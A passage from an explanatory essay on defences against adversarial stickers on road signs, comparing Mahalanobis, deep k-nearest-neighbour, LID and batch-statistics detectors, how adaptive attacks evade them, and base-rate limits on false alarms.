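Relabelling gives the right answer, because 0.30 is less than 0.55. Rejection needs a threshold, and no threshold rejects the attack while accepting the graffiti. A threshold below 0.30 rejects both, one between 0.30 and 0.32 rejects only the graffiti, and one above 0.32 accepts both. A more precise measurement wouldn't help, because the harmless sign is the more unusual one. RP2's stickers were designed to look like graffiti, so such an overlap is plausible.

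A defender could do better by comparing the classifier's output with the label of the nearest training image. For the stickered sign, the classifier outputs Speed Limit while the nearest image is a stop sign, so the program raises an alarm. For the harmless graffiti, both labels are Stop, so it raises no alarm. This check relies on the nearest image's label matching the actual sign, which an attacker may be able to prevent.

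### Mahalanobis detection

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, developed a rejection method that works with an existing classifier. It describes each class by the average position of its training images in feature space, together with how widely the images spread around their averages. If f(x) is the list of features for image x, the average for class c and the shared spread are

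$$\hat\mu_c=\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}f(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

where N_c is the number of training images in class c and N is the total. The score of a new image depends on the nearest class average:

$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance along each direction in units of the class's normal spread in that direction. Suppose a class has two unrelated features, one that typically varies by 3 and another that typically varies by 0.5. An image that differs from the class mean by 3 in the first feature has a squared distance of (3/3)² = 1, which is ordinary. An image that differs by 3 in the second feature is the same straight-line distance from the mean, but its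 squared Mahalanobis distance is (3/0.5)² = 36, which is very unusual.

All classes share one Σ partly because most have too few training images for a reliable estimate of their own Σ, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains.

The network's own confidence can't do this job. Write the squared distance to class c as

$$f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f-2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

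If each class follows a bell curve with the same spread, the probability of a class depends only on how the image's distance from that class's average compares with its distances from the other averages. Each squared distance includes a term that depends only on the image, so this term cancels out when the classes are compared. Mahalanobis detection keeps the term, which grows as an image moves away from all the classes. Suppose a feature has a spread of 1, with the average stop sign at 0 and the average speed-limit sign at 4. An image at 10 is six spreads from the nearer average, unlike anything in training, yet the calculated probability of Speed Limit is almost exactly 1.

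Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The program first changes the image very slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to widen the gap between the scores of normal and abnormal images. It also combines the scores from several layers in a weighted sum, with weights learned from examples of both kinds of image.

Measuring distance from the training data worked well for detecting images of things the network hadn't been trained to recognize. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the full Mahalanobis method rejected 96.4% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for a method that used the network's own confidence.

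They also tested it on four digital attacks. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results as the chance that a randomly chosen normal image gets a better score than a randomly chosen attacked one, so guessing would give 50%. It includes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an earlier method that also uses distances in feature space. "Known" means the weights came from examples of the same attack, and "new" means they came only from the one-step attack.

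| Attack | Mahalanobis, known | Mahalanobis, new | LID, known | LID, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 99.9% | – | 99.7% | – |
| Repeated small steps | 99.6% | 98.9% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% | 88.5% | 71.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8% | 93.9% | 82.2% | 77.5% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output, so their images tend to differ less from normal ones. The drop for DeepFool shows that a detector's performance can depend quite heavily on which attacks its developers considered. All four attacks were also designed only to fool the classifier, not to keep the Mahalanobis distance small.

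The method measures distance to class averages rather than to individual training images. If a class contains daylight pictures in one cluster and dusk pictures in another, the average lies between them, where there may be no training images. An attacked image that landed there would get a good score.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared each input with individual training images. Their method, DkNN, can relabel an input and also report how well the training data support the new label. It works as follows:

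1. Run the input through the network and record its activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images whose activations are most similar to the input's.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. A high count means weak support.
4. Compare that count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of normal labelled images held out for this purpose.

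In symbols, if Ω_λ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer λ, and A is the set of counts for the calibration images with their true labels, then

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda: i\ne j\}\big|,\qquad p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN chooses the label with the largest p, and that p is the answer's credibility.

Suppose a network has four layers and k is 75, which gives 300 neighbours. For a stickered sign, suppose 200 of these are stop signs, 80 are Speed Limit 45 signs and 20 are something else. The count is then 100 against Stop and 220 against Speed Limit 45. If 34 of 850 calibration signs have counts of at least 100, the answer is Stop with a credibility of 4%. So DkNN could recover the right label and still mark the sign as unusual. But a badly lit clean sign might get the same low credibility, which brings back the threshold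 problem.

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on GTSRB and other datasets. DkNN classified 93.6% of clean signs correctly, while the network alone classified 93.4% correctly. The next table shows accuracy under digital attack. The first two attacks could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its full range.

| Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Repeated small steps | 6.5% | 13.6% |
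| Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The large recovery in the last row probably occurs because Papernot and McDaniel set the attack to stop as soon as the image crosses into the wrong class. In the network's early layers, such an image's nearest neighbours still mostly belong to the true class, and they can outnumber the wrong-class neighbours in later layers. The other two attacks push images further into the wrong class. An attacker who wants a sticker to work from many angles also needs a comfortable margin, which RP2's stickers had on GTSRB-CNN at longer distances. Stickers may therefore be closer to these harder cases, though they also leave most of the sign's surface unchanged, which might keep its early-layer neighbours correct.

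DkNN often gave low credibility to its wrong answers and to images of things it wasn't trained to recognize. A version trained on handwritten digits gave letters an average credibility of 6%, while the network alone gave them an average confidence of 33%.

### Other distances

LID looks at how an input's distances to its neighbours grow. If the k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ to r_k, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

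$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed telling adversarial examples from normal images by their local intrinsic dimensionality, which is estimated from an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of about 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5, because they are all at nearly the same distance from the input and none is close by.

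A defender can also enlarge the collection of images. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019) describes a program that searches about 50 billion web pictures for those nearest to an input in feature space. It classifies those pictures instead of the input, in the hope that they are free of the attack. The method resisted digital attacks by people with limited knowledge of the defence. Features from earlier layers gave more protection, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that those from later layers gave more accurate answers. The same review says the defence doesn't work against an attacker who knows about it or about the image collection.

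SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training set. As *Q-SafeML* (2025) explains, it measures how far the two distributions differ, estimates how much accuracy may have dropped, and can call for a person to step in. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_v\big|F_{\text{train}}(v)-F_{\text{new}}(v)\big|$$

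Here F(v) is the share of images in which a given feature's value is at most v. SafeML originally had no rule for deciding when D is too large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) gives a systematic way to choose a threshold and works out how many inputs a batch needs.

Testing frames in batches is better suited to detecting gradual changes, such as fog or a dirty lens, than a single stickered sign. Suppose a car collects 30 frames of each of 100 signs, one of which has a sticker. The stickered sign's frames make up 1% of the batch, so they can change D by at most 0.01. With 3,000 frames and a very large training set, a standard test at the 5% level raises an alarm only when D exceeds about 0.025. The real threshold should be higher, because frames of the same sign resemble one another. A batch made up only of the stickered sign's frames avoids this dilution, but an unusual clean sign can then set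 off the alarm too.

Even a batch made up entirely of attacked images can go undetected. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried a related statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy, on sets of digital adversarial examples. The test failed to distinguish them from normal images with 100 handwritten digits and with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. SafeML uses different statistics and can look at a network's internal layers, so it might do better, but this result is a reason not to rely on batch comparisons to find attacks.

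### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account from the start. Carlini and Wagner tried such attacks on ten published detectors, using only digital changes to the images, and got past every one.

One of these detectors is a close relative of the methods above. It estimates how densely the training images of a class t are packed around an input:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac1{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|F(x)-F(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

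Here t is the class the network predicts, X_t contains the training images of that class, F gives the activations in the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. A low value means few training images of that class are nearby, so the program raises an alarm.

On CIFAR-10, this detector failed even when the attacker did not try to evade it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density than the clean image it came from. In feature space, these adversarial examples lay among the training images of the wrong class and were more typical of that class than the originals were of their own. If stickered signs behave the same way, a rejection method based on such features would accept them.

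On the simpler task of classifying handwritten digits, the detector did catch ordinary attacks. An attacker who knew about it could still evade it, but needed an average L2 change of 3.81 instead of 2.05, which was large enough that people could begin to notice something odd. Keeping the training set secret didn't help, because the attack worked equally well when the attacker used a separate 5% of the data.

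LID did even worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that it missed adversarial examples that the network classified with high confidence, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it. LID's inventors told them that it wasn't meant as a defence, but had also argued that it would be hard to evade. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found that LID was also ineffective against examples made for a different network, which many black-box attacks use. The respectable LID results in Lee and colleagues' experiments are therefore weak evidence of how any detector would cope with more confident or transferred attacks.

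DkNN seemed more promising, because an attacker has to change the neighbours at several layers at once. Papernot and McDaniel tested this with an adaptive attack designed to make an input's first-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and on 70.0% of house numbers when the limit was 0.1. They pointed out that many of the successful images also looked ambiguous to people or had turned into a different digit.

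Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, removed most of this protection with a better attack, which aimed at many neighbours in every layer. With handwritten digits and a limit of 0.2, DkNN's accuracy fell to 17.4%, compared with 88.9% under Papernot and McDaniel's attack. At 0.3 it fell to zero. A few of these images might mislead people too, but most images made under this kind of limit kept their meaning.

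Credibility gave only partial protection. When Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every answer with a credibility below 0.1, 28% of the adversarial examples still got through at the 0.2 limit, and 43% at the 0.3 limit. The same threshold cut accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. Accuracy would probably fall more on road signs, since clean GTSRB images get low credibility more often than clean digits do. The attack did not try to raise credibility, so these figures may overstate how well the defence works. In another version of the attack, with an L2 limit, DkNN classified 0.6% of the images correctly, and the successful attacks had an average credibility of 0.38.

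These defences fail for much the same reason: the network that gives the wrong answer also computes the features used to measure distance. An attacker who can search for a change that alters the answer can usually search for one that also makes the distance look normal. Using more layers or more neighbours makes the search harder, but the attacker can still influence all the information the defence uses. A certified patch defence avoids this problem by relying on parts of the picture that the sticker doesn't touch.

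It's less clear how far these results apply to stickers. Evasion should be harder with a sticker, because the attacker can't adjust every pixel and the printed pattern has to fool both the classifier and the distance measure from many positions. But the attacker can change the covered area as strongly as the printer allows, whereas most of the digital attacks made only small changes. Testing this would require computing a sticker to evade the distance defence, printing it, and photographing it on a real sign.

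### Newer features

A separate network could supply the distances, so that fooling the classifier wouldn't automatically fool the defence. In 2021, Moayeri and Feizi explored this with self-supervised features, which a network learns from images without labels. Such features don't depend on the classifier's boundaries between classes. But an attacker who knows which network the defender uses can target both it and the classifier, and most popular feature networks are free to download.

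*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) examines a system that uses DINOv2, a large self-supervised network, to compare each small square of a picture with squares from a few normal examples. The system flags any square without a close match. Altering the picture's pixels can disturb these distances, which suggests that modern features need their own protection. The proposed defence makes several slightly shifted copies of the picture, so that the attack no longer lines up with DINOv2's fixed grid of squares, and takes the median distance. It also trains a small component to clean up the features. The shifts would probably do little against a physical sticker, because an attacker already has to make the sticker work when the sign moves within the picture.

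Making the features robust to adversarial attacks may help more, as it did for Croce and colleagues' perceptual measures, but nobody has shown how far from the training data a stickered sign would be when measured with such features.

Other recent detectors look for resemblance to known attacks instead of distance from normal images. For *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025), Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues built a growing database of attack patches and attacked images. Their program retrieves the entries most similar to a new picture and asks a vision-language model whether the picture contains an attack. The best model, Gemini-2.0, was right 98% of the time. In principle, this method could distinguish a speckled computed patch from ordinary graffiti even when both are equally far from clean signs. It would probably do worse on a sticker designed to look like graffiti, or on a type of attack missing from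 the database.

A related approach trains a detector on examples of patches. *The Unseen Adversaries* feeds features from two standard networks to simpler classifiers, and tests those classifiers separately on patches from the training data and on new ones. Without separate tests, a detector could score well just by recognising particular patches.

The 2026 experiments by MohajerAnsari and colleagues included physical stickers but didn't test a distance defence. When they retrained their four classifiers with help from a vision-language model, the number of correct answers on the speed-limit sign with printed bars rose from 6 to 12 out of 16. The sample is small and the attack didn't target the retrained networks, but the result fits the idea that better features can keep a stickered sign on the right side of the decision boundary. The experiment didn't measure whether such features also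 keep the sign close to others of its class.

### How many alarms would be real?

Attacks on road signs are presumably very rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that 1 sign in 100,000 has an adversarial sticker, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other signs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.00001}{0.95\times 0.00001+0.01\times 0.99999}\approx 0.00095$$

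or about 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 signs, the detector would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and, usually, the single attacked one. With Lee and colleagues' threshold, which rejects 5% of normal images, only about 1 alarm in 5,000 would be real.

Even if the detector caught every attack, still only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about 1 alarm in 12 would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the rate would have to be roughly 1 in 100,000.

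Graffiti makes such rates hard to reach. If 1 sign in 100 has harmless graffiti or an ordinary sticker, and the detector flags all of them, those signs alone cause about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 signs. Taking several frames of each sign removes some random errors but not these false alarms, because the graffiti or sticker is in every frame.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a useless detector can still have high overall accuracy. The acceptable rate depends on what the car does after an alarm. A 1% rate means 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 signs, which may be too many if the car brakes each time but might be acceptable if it only checks its map or waits for another frame.

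### When the nearest label would be right

Relabelling doesn't need a threshold, and there is a reasonable case for it. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the classes in standard image sets are often well separated, with images of different classes further apart than an attacker usually moves an image. Lee and colleagues found similar separation in their network's final features, where a two-dimensional map of test photographs showed all ten CIFAR-10 classes clearly apart. If classes are far enough apart, an attack has to move an image a long way before its nearest neighbour has the wrong label.

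The triangle inequality shows how far. Let a be the distance from a clean stop sign to its nearest training stop sign, and s the distance that the sticker adds. Let D be the smallest distance between any training stop sign and any training image of another class. The stickered sign is at most a + s from a stop sign and at least D − (a + s) from everything else. Its nearest label must be right if

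$$a+s<\frac D2$$

This holds for any sticker that moves the image by no more than s, including one made by an attacker who knows about the defence. If the clean sign is at the invented distance of 0.15 and the sticker adds another 0.15, D must be more than 0.60 for this to hold.

D depends on the pair of signs. A red octagon is easy to tell from a white rectangle, but the German signs for 30 and 80 km/h differ only in part of one digit. Good separation on average doesn't protect the closest pairs, and an attacker can choose which sign to alter.

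A large enough training set should make a small, but progress is slow when images can vary in many ways. If they vary in m independent ways, the typical distance to the nearest of n training images shrinks roughly as

$$a\propto n^{-1/m}$$

so halving the distance takes 2^m times as many images. A sign's picture changes with distance, angle, light, blur, wear and background, among other things. If m is only 10, halving a takes 1,024 times as many pictures, or about 53 million instead of GTSRB's 51,840. The 50 billion web images in the nearest-neighbour search are about a million times as many as GTSRB has, yet even if all of them showed road signs, they would reduce the distance only by a factor of about 4. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell raised this difficulty of covering high-dimensional data with samples in 2018.

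Adding more clean images also doesn't affect s. A sticker changes the picture in ways that ordinary signs don't vary, so a training set could cover every normal view of a stop sign and still contain nothing similar to the stickered one. Adding photographs of signs with many kinds of harmless stickers might help, because some of them could be closer to the stickered sign.

The remaining option is a better distance measure. A sound perceptual measure should keep s small, since people still recognise the sign, and a small s might be enough to recover the true label. LPIPS is a poor candidate because attackers can manipulate it. A measure that matched how people judge appearance could still give a fairly large s. The ideal measure would respond only to which sign the picture shows, but building one is nearly the same task as building a classifier that stickers can't fool.

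Pixel distances avoid that circularity, because no trained network computes them. In Sitawarin and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, successful attacks on plain nearest-neighbour classification in pixels needed a larger average L2 change (6.6) than attacks on DkNN (2.2). However, the plain method was less accurate on clean digits, at 95.7% compared with 98.8%. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) notes that plain nearest-neighbour methods are slow with large collections and inaccurate on most real images. Road signs would be particularly difficult, because a sticker and a slight shift in the camera's position both cause a large change in pixel distance.
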